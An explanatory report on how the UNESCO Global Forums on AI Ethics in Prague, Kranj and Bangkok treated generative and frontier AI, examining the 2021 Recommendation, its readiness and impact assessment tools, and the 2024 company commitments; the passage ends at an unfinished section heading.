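# How the UNESCO Global Forums on AI Ethics Addressed Generative and Frontier AI

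## The UNESCO Recommendation, the Prague forum and the arrival of ChatGPT

The UNESCO Global Forums on the Ethics of AI are international meetings at which ministers, officials, researchers and companies discuss how governments should handle artificial intelligence. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Four forums have taken place so far, in Prague (December 2022), Kranj, Slovenia (February 2024), Bangkok (June 2025) and Riyadh (September 2026). Their common text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, a year before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT.

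The standard therefore predates the systems that now dominate the subject. ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, to a mass public. It runs on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Within a year, governments had begun separate diplomatic talks, starting with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit dealt with "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and with catastrophic risk, or very large and possibly irreversible harm, for example through AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. How far the UNESCO forums dealt with these topics depended a good deal on what the Recommendation covered.

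### A voluntary standard

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) on 23 November 2021. They are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures their constitutions allow. It addresses states both as users and developers of AI and as the authorities that regulate others. It also offers ethical guidance to companies and universities, and states are supposed to involve them in applying it. The United States, where OpenAI is based, was not a member at the time because it had withdrawn from UNESCO under the Trump administration, as Fox News noted in 2023.

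The Recommendation describes AI systems as those that process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. It does not give a single definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology. The description covers both large language models and programs that score benefit claims. The Recommendation applies to every stage of a system's life, from research and design through deployment to "disassembly and termination", and so includes the training of a model.

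The Recommendation sets out four values: human rights and dignity, the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. These are followed by ten principles and eleven policy areas. Most of the principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, concern harms that AI was already causing in 2021, but three bear more directly on powerful systems.

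Under the principle of *proportionality and do no harm*, anyone who chooses an AI method should be able to show that it suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights and rests on rigorous science. A human should make the final decision when it is hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The principle also rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

The Recommendation covers *safety and security* in one two-sentence paragraph. It says that actors should prevent and eliminate unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack throughout a system's life. The only means it names is better access to good data, with privacy protected, so that developers can train and validate their models properly. This is sensible advice for a system that sorts loan applications, but it offers little guidance for a general-purpose model whose abilities the developer may discover only after training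 it.

The principle of *human oversight* allows people to hand control to an AI system in limited contexts for effectiveness, but the decision and the responsibility remain theirs. This assumes that people can take back the control they cede, which researchers worried about loss of control doubt.

Nothing in the 141 paragraphs mentions foundation models, limits the training of powerful models or names catastrophic risk. The drafters did anticipate some of what generative AI later made urgent. States should examine how AI affects the owners of works that developers use for training, draw up guidelines covering chatbots and companion robots, and make sure people can tell whether they are dealing with a machine. For large-scale risk the nearest provisions are these:

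| Paragraph | What states and others should do | Where it stops short |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Test systems broadly before release | Covers systems "identified as potential risks to human rights"; the trigger is the market, not training |
| 55 | Work with researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses | Names no such uses and puts no duty on the developer of a general model |
| 64 | Develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency"; fund research on safety and security risks | Fixes no level, and no consequence for missing one |
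| 86 | Favour the precautionary principle where nobody can show that an application works as intended or that its safeguards justify it | Sits in the chapter on the environment and concerns applications |

Paragraph 64 comes closest. It can be read generously as a call for AI safety testing, made a year before most people had talked to a chatbot. But it left the work to states, international organizations and "other relevant bodies" in general. In paragraph 49, UNESCO itself undertook to build two assessment tools.

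### One tool for countries, another for systems

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), or RAM, describes how to assess a country's readiness for AI. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the help of a national team from government, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO. They begin with general questions, such as which ministry is responsible for AI, and then examine five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical.

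Many of the questions have follow-ups that go beyond whether a law or policy exists. They cover whether the national AI strategy has a budget, whether anyone has checked that the data protection act works, and whether a court or regulator can demand information about how an AI system works internally. Public datasets supply figures on matters such as research spending and the gap between men's and women's internet use. Two questions bear directly on language models: whether enough online material exists to train AI in the country's official languages, and whether enough exists in its indigenous ones. The assessment ends with a country report that includes a roadmap. UNESCO uses the report to plan capacity-building, which means helping governments gain the skills, staff and rules they need. UNESCO stresses that it does not rank countries.

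The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) examines a single AI system. An early UNESCO flyer, published before the tools were ready, said it was for developers. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) instead names officials who buy AI for governments as the main users, though companies may use it too. The team first describes the system, including its aim, its users, how widely it will run, whether people can opt out, and whether it is built on an off-the-shelf model such as ChatGPT. It then screens the system by checking whether something other than an algorithm would do the job, whether anyone could use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, and whether its effects are hard to reverse. After that, the team decides who is responsible for what and which affected groups to consult.

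UNESCO's toolkit then goes through the organization's principles one by one, checking the safeguards and listing likely benefits and harms. For each harm, it estimates the gravity, the people affected, the timescale, the likelihood and the chance of putting things right. It also describes the extreme cases in which someone should stop the system at once. The top grade of gravity is "catastrophic", but the example given is modest, a system whose operators cannot detect that someone has tampered with the data.

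UNESCO has both a Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) and an Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) because a government needs a data protection law and trained staff to judge the AI it buys, but can still buy a bad system when it has both. Neither tool fully covers foundation models, which a few companies train and agencies all over the world use through products built on them. A RAM can show that a country has no regulator able to question those companies, but it does not examine the model. An EIA can examine the chatbot that a ministry builds on the model, but the ministry will know little about the model itself. UNESCO acknowledges that buyers may lack the knowledge to fill in whole sections and advises them to take those questions to the supplier, who may not answer.

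### Prague, 13 December 2022

UNESCO launched both tools at the first forum, which the Czech government hosted in Prague under its presidency of the Council of the European Union. OpenAI had released ChatGPT thirteen days earlier, on 30 November, and the chatbot gained a million users within five days, according to the reading guide *Introduction to the Readings*.

The forum's theme was "Ensuring inclusion in the AI world". In its announcement, partly preserved in the repost *First Global Forum on Ethics of AI held in Prague* (2022), UNESCO named unequal benefits, risks to human rights and growing inequality as the problems. It added that most governments wanted to reduce the risks but many lacked the capacity to regulate. These concerns were about governments and the people they serve rather than the capabilities of particular models.

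ActuIA (2022), a French AI news site, published the Prague forum's programme beforehand, and Inria Chile (2023), the Chilean arm of a French computing research institute, published an account afterwards. The two largely agree. The Czech foreign minister, UNESCO's Director-General Audrey Azoulay and a European Commission official opened the day. Two keynotes followed, then a ministerial session on carrying out the Recommendation. Inria Chile lists thirteen governments as present, of which eight were European, three were Latin American and the other two were South Korea and Indonesia. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, although an official of the American standards institute NIST took part in an expert roundtable.

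There were two such roundtables, one for each tool. The RAM discussion had inclusion, transparency and non-discrimination in its title, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) announced that it would speak there about discrimination, drawing on its work on bias in algorithms. GoodAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that Marek Rosa, head of the Czech company, gave a private-sector view at the EIA roundtable. Nayat Sánchez-Pi, the director of Inria Chile, argued that ethical evaluation should be part of the whole cycle of building a system, not a separate step at the end. She also asked for more formal verification of AI software, with "certificates and safety proofs", which is the closest any recorded remark from Prague comes to technical AI safety. Her example was scikit-learn, a free software library for fairly conventional machine learning.

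None of the accounts of the day mentions ChatGPT, which is less odd than it looks now. Brian Tarran attended another AI ethics conference that month, run by the British trade body techUK, and a year later found only two mentions of the chatbot in his notes (*AI and digital ethics in 2023*, Tarran 2023). The EIA that UNESCO published in 2023 discusses attacks on ChatGPT and Bing Chat, but that passage cites work from 2023, so it at least cannot have been in the version presented in Prague.

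Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of the Recommendation, gave the two opening keynotes. ActuIA listed Russell's talk, "Securing an Ethical Path for AI", as remote. Russell is a leading academic voice on the danger that humans lose control of AI. In the abstract of another lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with AI* at UC Irvine, he argued that Alan Turing, who predicted that machines would end up in control, was right to worry, but that a provably beneficial kind of AI could prevent this. No transcript, recording or summary of the Prague talk has turned up, so it is unknown whether he raised loss of control with the ministers.

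### "All the necessary safeguards"

Three months later, in March 2023, more than a thousand technology workers and experts, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. UNESCO responded on 30 March by calling on governments to implement the Recommendation immediately. Its position was that the Recommendation already contained the safeguards needed. CGTN's *UN urges AI ethics recommendation enforcement after GPT-4 pause call* (2023) quotes Azoulay as saying that it "provides all the necessary safeguards", while Coordinates' reprint of the release, *UNESCO calls on all Governments to implement Global Ethical Framework without delay* (2023), attributes the claim to UNESCO itself.

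The claim does not answer the letter. The signatories wanted developers to stop training models above a certain level of capability for a certain time. The Recommendation sets no such level and has no procedure for a pause. It provides for testing before a system reaches the market, whereas the letter was about systems that did not yet exist. States may also choose whether to enact the "safeguards".

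The Recommendation would allow a government to restrict training, but it does not itself provide that safeguard. It covers research and development as well as use, offers societies a basis to "accept or reject AI technologies", and endorses precaution, all of which a government could cite in support of restrictions. UNESCO could therefore be defended better than it was in its own press release, on the grounds that the norms were adequate and only national law was missing. Azoulay did say, in the statement that Fox News quoted, that it was "high time" for strategies and regulations at national level.

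The claim is stronger for the concerns that UNESCO itself listed in the release: discrimination and stereotyping, disinformation, privacy, data protection, and human and environmental rights. The Recommendation covers all of these at length, but they were in effect different concerns from those raised in the letter.

UNESCO did so again in June, with a policy paper on foundation models. The announcement, reprinted as ArtDependence's *UNESCO Publishes Policy Paper on AI Foundation Models* (2023), fairly described the open letter as a warning about a future in which artificial general intelligence becomes a reality. The paper itself examined the "known effects" of tools like ChatGPT against each principle and policy area of the Recommendation. The announcement mentioned disinformation, the amplification of bias, and malicious uses such as deepfakes, and it offered a procedure for assessing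 systems before and after release. The Decoder's *UNESCO publishes policy paper on AI foundation models* quoted a passage suggesting that OpenAI disclose the full dataset behind GPT-4 and have ChatGPT give references for its factual claims. In the Recommendation, UNESCO had never told a named company what to do about a named model. Disclosing the data and giving references would make a model easier to check, but would have little effect on how powerful the next one became.

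UNESCO explained why it treated the new systems this way in its text for a session of a UN forum on the information society that year, ITU's *WSIS Action Lines C10*. It called ChatGPT and the image generators "simply the latest examples" of why AI needs ethical oversight. Its list of concerns did include "new vectors for cyberattacks", between plagiarism and the lawful use of online data.

Ramos developed the argument in October 2023, in a video address to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting held that year in Kyoto. IGF's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023) records the address in rough live captions. She argued that generative systems reproduce the ethical problems of earlier AI and "massively scale up" many of them. ChatGPT wrote stories in which female characters had less power and were defined by their looks and family roles. A researcher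 could not get the image generator Midjourney to show a Black doctor treating white children, whatever the prompt. She considered some problems new, chiefly copyright and authorship, and objected to the concentration of economic and cultural power in a few companies and countries. She said companies had "unleashed" experimental tools on the public, and she proposed completing the EIA before release, though UNESCO was still piloting it. The RAM was further along, with about 50 governments involved.

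The captions of her address contain nothing about loss of control, weapons or limits on training. In the opening discussion, only Dawit Bekele used the word "catastrophic", to describe what deepfakes might do to societies that cannot tell true from false. Ramos's position is still coherent, because if new models mostly enlarge old harms, a standard written for those harms needs enforcing more than rewriting. The pause letter's signatories would reply that some harms do not first occur in a smaller form that people can learn from. Ramos ended by looking ahead to the next forum, in Slovenia, where UNESCO planned to present a model framework for governing AI.

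### What the record can support

Most public information about the forums comes from hosts' summaries, published speeches, press releases and participants' blogs. Less is available for Prague, and the fullest list of speakers there dates from before the event. These sources mostly cover launches, themes and dignitaries, and rarely report questions from the floor or disagreements between ministers, so a subject they omit may still have been discussed. Claims about what UNESCO adopted or published are easier to verify because the Recommendation itself is public.

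## The Kranj forum of 2024: national readiness, company commitments and generative AI

The second forum met on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Brdo Congress Centre near Kranj, fourteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three months after the Bletchley summit. Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation organised it under the theme "Changing the Landscape of AI Governance". More than 600 people attended, from 67 countries according to Xinhua's *China willing to join global efforts on AI ethics, governance* (2024). Two of the governments missing from the Prague list took part this time. China sent a vice-minister of education, Wang Jiayi, and the United States sent Seth Center, its deputy envoy for critical and emerging technologies. Ministers were familiar with chatbots by then, so Kranj is a fairer test than Prague of how the forums addressed generative AI.

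### Two days at Brdo

The Slovenian government reported on the forum in instalments: *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* on Monday, *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle* on Tuesday morning and *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge* on Tuesday afternoon. Together they give this programme:

| Half-day | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Monday morning | Two panels on how ready countries are for AI |
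| Monday afternoon | A new observatory; the official opening; ministers on regional approaches; regulation; AI and the environment |
| Tuesday morning | Inclusive AI; whether governance systems need "re-engineering" |
| Tuesday afternoon | Business; courts; gender; digital platforms; civil society |

The entire first morning was about national readiness. Representatives of fifteen countries, from Senegal and Vietnam to Estonia and the United States, described their progress with the RAM, UNESCO's readiness review. They talked mostly about institutions. Dana Morris Dixon, from the Jamaican prime minister's office, said that three members of the country's working body on AI were under 30. Romania had an AI adviser in its prime minister's office whom companies could also consult. Center recommended thinking like basketball players, who have little time and must stay mobile and learn fast. According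 to the Government of Slovenia, another 150 countries would soon join the roughly 50 already using the RAM, but that total would exceed the number of UNESCO members.

On Tuesday afternoon, the panel on courts called for training judges to apply existing human rights law to AI. Elena Estavillo, of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, told the gender panel that the systems needed fixing, not women. UNESCO (2024) reported that Women4Ethical AI, a network it launched at the forum, issued a statement there asking for more cooperation on gender-inclusive AI. The platforms panel, whose agenda included gender-based violence, media literacy and elections, came closest to addressing the everyday dangers of generative AI.

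The Government of Slovenia lists "safety" and "security" among the words that speakers used most that afternoon, along with trust, fairness and privacy. None of the five panels was about advanced models, so the speakers probably meant the safe use of AI in general rather than the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

### A Chinese proposal for national models

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the most specific proposal about generative AI. He told the panel on inclusive AI that each country should develop its own generative AI, using its own data and language. He said this would let people learn about AI in their own language and give cultures more contact with one another. He compared the idea to UNESCO's work on heritage, in which each culture is unique and all of them together form a world heritage. He thought chatbots were poor guides to traditional culture, saying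 that AI was no "digital Aristotle", though it could find a lot of material about Aristotle.

Many governments already wanted something similar, usually as much for power as for culture. Xinhua's *World Insights* (2024), a background article on the forum, describes "sovereign AI" as state support for computing infrastructure, large models trained on data that fit a country's culture, and local products. Its examples include the French company Mistral, YandexGPT in Russia and an Indian minister who insisted that India must have its own sovereign AI. The argument is that American companies dominate the field and most training data is in English, so other countries risk depending on foreign suppliers.

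Most countries lack the data, the computers or both to build their own models. Many languages have too little online text to train a model, a gap that the RAM checks for. Renata Vicentini Mielli, from Brazil's science ministry, called for investment in data centres so that countries could keep control of data on health, education and security. Inma Martinez, of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative, conceded that universities could not compete with private companies and asked states to fund university research. National models would also mean many more developers to supervise, though the Government of Slovenia does not report that anyone on the panel raised this.

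Zeng himself takes catastrophic risk seriously. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of human extinction, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). Two months later he briefed the UN Security Council, and the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023) gives the text. He said that AI could cause human extinction in the short term, because people had no protection against AI that exploits human weakness, and in the long term, because nobody had given a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, any practical reason to protect them.

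At Kranj, by contrast, he pointed out that AI does almost nothing about poverty, hunger or clean water because there is little profit in them, according to the Slovenian report. He may well have adapted his remarks to the panel he was on. A participant could believe in extinction risk and still not raise it at a UNESCO forum, so the lack of discussion there is weak evidence about what the participants thought.

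### Ready for ChatGPT, or only for earlier AI?

Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, made a strong case for UNESCO's approach in an interview after the forum, UN Geneva's *How to develop 'ethical AI' and avoid potential dangers*. She said that Chile had been among the first countries to carry out the Recommendation. When ChatGPT arrived, the country already had expert research centres, officials who understood the subject, and companies working with AI. The government then issued instructions to its agencies on responsible use and hoped to send a bill to Congress in March.

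This is the first claimed benefit that someone could check. If Etcheverry is right, a standard written before generative AI helped a government respond to it, because the standard had made the government build expertise useful for any kind of AI. But she was describing her own government's record, and the research centres and AI companies might have existed without the Recommendation. Her main example of good practice did not use generative AI either. The agency that pays social benefits used a model to predict which people were least likely to claim what they were owed, then sent staff to visit them. This use of AI is humane, but such systems were already well known in 2021, when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation.

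Björn Ulvaeus, the ABBA songwriter and president of CISAC, a confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, spoke about a harm that comes from generative AI. He told the ministers that AI could create great art and new jobs, but that governments had to make sure it served human creators "rather than replacing and supressing" them, according to the text CISAC published. Unlike a program that scores benefit claims, a program that writes songs competes with songwriters, and it may have been trained on their work. The 2021 Recommendation had already raised this problem, so it was not out of date on this point.

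### Tool or threat

Igor Papič, Slovenia's minister of higher education and science, opened the second day by calling AI a tool and not a threat. He preferred the term "virtual intelligence" because the machines were still far from intelligent, and he suggested talking about the ethics of the people who use them. "If you think great things are already happening, forget it," Huub Jansen of the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure said later that morning, because this was just the beginning. He said everyone agreed that the process needed controlling, but no one knew how. The Netherlands had set up a working group of the authorities concerned, which was mostly learning by doing.

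These positions lead to different policies. If AI is a tool whose ethics depend on its users, a government can concentrate on regulating users and teaching people to use it well. If the systems keep changing, somebody also has to track what each new one can do. Jansen has turned out to be right about the pace of change. But he wanted control to ensure a fair distribution of resources and trustworthy AI, which was not the Bletchley argument, and the Slovenian report does not record him mentioning weapons or loss of control.

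Other speakers thought the talk of risk had already gone too far. Fadi Daou, of the ethics organisation Globethics, objected that AI governance centred on regulation and risk management. In *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum* (Globethics, 2024), he argued that governance should mainly set a strategy and raise money for inclusive innovation, and he invited others to help find investment funds. This makes sense for a country with hardly any AI industry, because rules on how to build AI safely do little for people who have no access to it, but it does not address harms from AI that the country imports.

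At the session on civil society, Anita Gurumurthy of the NGO IT for Change spoke about global economic injustice, the influence of the big technology companies and the need to "decolonize frontier technology", according to her organization. Her concerns were about who controls the technology and who gains from it, whereas the worry about frontier AI at Bletchley was what the most capable models might do.

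Simona-Mirela Miculescu, president of UNESCO's General Conference, came closest to making a technical safety proposal. In UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she urged people to "educate" AI in internationally agreed standards and to embed shared values "within each algorithm", but she did not say how. Her request is roughly what researchers call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values its makers intend, which they regard as hard and unsolved.

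### The Council of Europe's speech

Slovenia's digital ministry streamed the discussions on YouTube, but most written accounts of them are short summaries. An exception is the opening address by the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation, which the Council published in full. Marija Pejčinović Burić (2024), in *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "one of the fundamental challenges facing humankind". She then gave examples that were a good deal smaller:

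- AI already interferes with the technology and organisation behind election campaigns, sometimes through deliberate attacks.
- Bias, discrimination or mistakes by AI can endanger the right to a fair trial.
- Prisons and probation, facial recognition and health care are further areas where the Council has made rules, though she did not spell out the harms there.

She did not mention generative AI, ChatGPT or foundation models. She also said nothing about AI-aided weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control, or about several harms that others at the forum discussed, such as the effects on copyright. She used the word "frontier" only to describe AI itself as "a new frontier for humanity".

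One short speech cannot represent two days of discussion. Elections and courts were also the obvious examples for her to choose, because the Council's remit is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike UNESCO, the Council was about to finish negotiating a legally binding convention on AI, with the United States, Canada and Japan taking part alongside its own members. She described much the same harms as UNESCO did, but states that ratified the convention would have to act on them.

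### An observatory for policy and a pool of experts

On Monday afternoon Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO presented the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory with David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and Reinhard Scholl of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Leslie's university, Queen Mary University of London, says in *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory* that the observatory will help people deal with the risks of AI, "especially generative AI technologies like ChatGPT". Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco were the first countries to share their readiness results there. The Patrick McGovern Foundation supported the project.

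lifelong-learning.lu's *UNESCO launches Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory* (2024) describes the contents of the Observatory's website: country profiles, the RAM results, a "lab" where experts publish research and recommendations, and worldwide figures on national strategies, investment, patents and reported AI incidents. Ramos explained that governments had moved on from asking whether to regulate AI to asking how, and a ministry can use the site to see how others have done it. The Observatory mainly tracks policy and does not test new models to find out what they can do. Only the incident figures concern how AI systems behave, and they cover problems that have already occurred.

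UNESCO also launched AI Ethics Experts without Borders, which lends specialists to governments. The pool includes consultants, academics, civil servants and people from companies, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024). They advise on request, mainly using the RAM and the EIA, UNESCO's procedure for checking a single system. The network's listed partners include more than 70 member states and universities such as Harvard and the University of Ghana. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and EU are partnering to accelerate the implementation of Recommendations*, the European Commission provided 4 million euros for joint work with UNESCO, including the network and the forum.

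This could matter more than the website, because a small ministry is usually short of people rather than documents. Whether it helps with foundation models depends on whom UNESCO recruits. An expert who knows how developers test large models could tell a government what to ask a supplier, even if the standard tools do not cover those questions.

### Eight companies and the word "compels"

UNESCO expected "around ten" private groups to sign up to its principles on the first day, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO's Global Forum on Artificial Intelligence to help countries strengthen global AI*. Eight did:

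- Microsoft
- Salesforce, an American business software company
- Lenovo
- LG AI Research, the AI arm of the South Korean LG group
- Mastercard
- Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company
- GSMA, the association of mobile network operators
- INNIT, a food technology company from Silicon Valley

CGTN (2024) puts the signing on Monday, and STA's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024) puts it on Tuesday.

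Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, did not sign at Kranj. Seven months earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told the Security Council that companies with large computers and pools of data would probably continue to define the technology. His examples, reported in the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft was the important exception because it was OpenAI's main backer and sold its models, but its signature did not commit OpenAI. Several of the companies that did not sign at Kranj signed safety commitments in Seoul that May.

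UNESCO said in its press release *AI Ethics* that the agreement "compels the companies to fully play their role in guaranteeing human rights". The fullest description of the two-page letter, in Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics*, supports a weaker claim. The letter's title describes it as a "Commitment of Private Sector Companies to collaborate with UNESCO", and the companies' specific promise was also to collaborate.

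Parts of the letter are firm. The companies agreed that they must carry out due diligence to identify harm their AI does, and must take timely steps to prevent, reduce or remedy it. They called this "an ethical minimum which must be upheld". They accepted that testing before release is essential but not enough, and that they also need to assess risks afterwards, because updates and further training can change a system already on the market. Assessing risks after release goes a little beyond the Recommendation's request for broad testing before release, and it suits generative models, which developers often alter after launch.

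However, an agreement can compel its signatories only if there is a way to tell when one has broken it and a consequence for doing so. Neither UNESCO nor Media Rights Agenda mentions a test that a product must pass, a deadline, an outside inspector or a penalty. The remedies are to be "in line with domestic legislation", so any legal force would come from national law, which already applied to the companies. UN News' *World News in Brief* said, more accurately, that the companies had "pledged". UNESCO also called this the first time that companies had engaged with the UN in this area, which seems to conflict with Clark's appearance before the Security Council. UNESCO may have meant the first signed commitment.

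The companies acknowledged in the letter that "rapidly proliferating generative AI models" were becoming more powerful. The risks they listed were inequality, disinformation and hate speech, discrimination, cyberattacks and fraud, loss of privacy, damage to intellectual property and the erosion of democratic norms. Of these, only cyberattacks would also have been near the top of the safety summits' list. The letter's list omits biological weapons, which Clark had raised at the Security Council, and systems that escape human control.

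When UN News asked what signing meant in practice, Microsoft's Mary Snapp described the office of responsible AI that the company created in 2019. Its staff do "red teaming", trying to get an AI to do harmful things so that the company can prevent them. This work is more relevant to dangerous models than most of what the forum discussed, but Microsoft was already doing it five years before Kranj, and Snapp did not name anything the company would start doing because it had signed.

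Under the agreement, Salesforce joined UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, which Microsoft and Telefónica chair, and agreed to conduct impact assessments and promote the Recommendation to other companies, according to UNESCO. The council has since opened a branch in Uruguay, according to Quanam, a company on the branch's board.

At the signing, UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, called on all technology companies to follow the first eight. Two years later, UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published a study of 2,972 companies in eleven sectors. About 44% reported an AI strategy, but only one in ten had publicly committed to any governance framework, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance* adds that few reported assessing the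 effects of their AI on ethics or human rights. These figures suggest that few other companies had followed the first eight, but they cover companies in general and so do not show whether the eight kept their commitments.

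## The Bangkok forum of 2025 and the Riyadh forum of 2026: putting the Recommendation into practice

UNESCO and the Thai government held the third forum in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, sixteen months after Kranj. The theme was "Ethical Governance of AI in Motion", according to Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025*. UNESCO had its standard and assessment tools by then, and the organisers mostly wanted to know what progress governments had made in using them.

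Attendance figures for the Bangkok forum differ. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* gives UNESCO's early figure of more than 1,200 participants from 88 countries. Seven months later, IRCAI, a research centre in Ljubljana that works under UNESCO's auspices, gave a figure of more than 2,700 from 90 countries in *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026). IPST's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025), a Thai press release issued during the forum, gives the number of countries as 104. Nobody has explained the differences, though the largest head count may include people who attended only side events or followed online.

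### Twenty-two sessions

The forum had 22 thematic sessions. The adult education association ASPBAE, whose secretary-general attended, lists the forum's subjects as education, gender, the environment, health, disaster risk reduction, disability, culture, neurotechnology, quantum computing and the courts. Neither this list nor a shorter one from Media Rights Agenda includes frontier AI or catastrophic risk.

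The organisers made room for speculative technology, including quantum computers and devices that read or alter brain activity, both of which affected far fewer people in 2025 than large language models did. Generative AI presumably came up under education and culture, where it was already causing problems. A speaker could also have raised advanced models in the session on AI in science, where the panel included Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. But IE University's *Theodore Lechterman leads discussion on AI in Scientific Research* describes a discussion of scientific opportunities, research integrity and the "jungle of competing norms" that researchers face.

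Audrey Azoulay's opening address was about who would benefit from AI. She spoke of health care in remote areas and higher farm yields, and her main warning was that the gap would widen between people able to use AI and people left behind, according to The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025). She also reported that more than 70 countries were using the RAM, up from about 50 at the time of Kranj, and that UNESCO had trained over 8,000 judges and other legal professionals.

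The longest account of the speech, The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics*, quotes her describing UNESCO's mission as "to prepare the world for AI and to prepare AI for the world". The measures she listed were a business council, country assessments, training and new networks. These prepare institutions but don't change the models, although preparing AI for the world could also describe safety research. Neither account reports her mentioning weapons or loss of control.

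Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, gave a keynote the same day. It is available on video (Lanier, *The 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI*, 2025), but the written accounts of the forum do not report what he said. ASPBAE's summary of a session that set the context for the forum includes the conclusion that designing AI to seem human misleads people and makes its developers less accountable, so AI should support people and not imitate them. Lanier has argued much the same in his own writing, but ASPBAE does not attribute the point to him or anyone else. It is a good point about chatbots, but a developer could follow the advice fully and still release a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

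Gabriela Ramos, who was then running to succeed Azoulay, explained the thinking behind this agenda that week in *From code to cooperation* (2025), an article in the newspaper Mail & Guardian. She noted how fast ChatGPT had spread, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the largest firms were no longer the only ones able to build foundation models. She wrote that many breakthroughs were outpacing people's understanding of them. Yet she thought the real question was whether governments, young people and businesses were ready to guide AI, "not what AI can do". The two questions are hard to separate, because a ministry needs different staff to prepare for biased benefit software than for automated cyberattacks, and it cannot choose between them without some idea of what the systems can do.

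### Who stayed away

The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens*, reprinted from the *South China Morning Post*, was the most sceptical report from Bangkok. UNESCO had paid for the journalist's trip. The article cites unnamed analysts as saying that the race between the United States and China left the Recommendation a long way from becoming a universal framework that countries could act on. American lawmakers had just introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools out of the federal government.

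Attendance in Bangkok supported the analysts' view. Both governments had sent officials to Kranj, but neither sent a delegation to Bangkok. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were also absent. The companies that attended included Microsoft, Salesforce and the German software firm SAP, according to The Thaiger's *UNESCO*. Microsoft and Salesforce had already signed UNESCO's letter at Kranj. Most of the 35 ministers were from Asia-Pacific, Africa and Latin America.

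The absences help to explain the agenda. Irakli Khodeli, who heads the ethics work in UNESCO's AI unit, told the *Post* that some countries put "security" first and others "access to AI". A minister from Zambia or Zimbabwe has good reason to choose access, and little influence over how a laboratory in California trains its next model. Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, promised in her speech 90,000 AI professionals and more than $15 billion for infrastructure. A senior official in her digital ministry said that Thailand would not take sides between the two powers and would try to build its own AI ecosystem.

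Khodeli insisted that the forum was "not a talk shop" but a workshop where members exchanged notes. Zeng Yi was less sure that these exchanges produced results. He told one panel that countries easily agree on a word such as "transparency" but find it much harder to turn that word into measures.

### A network of supervisors

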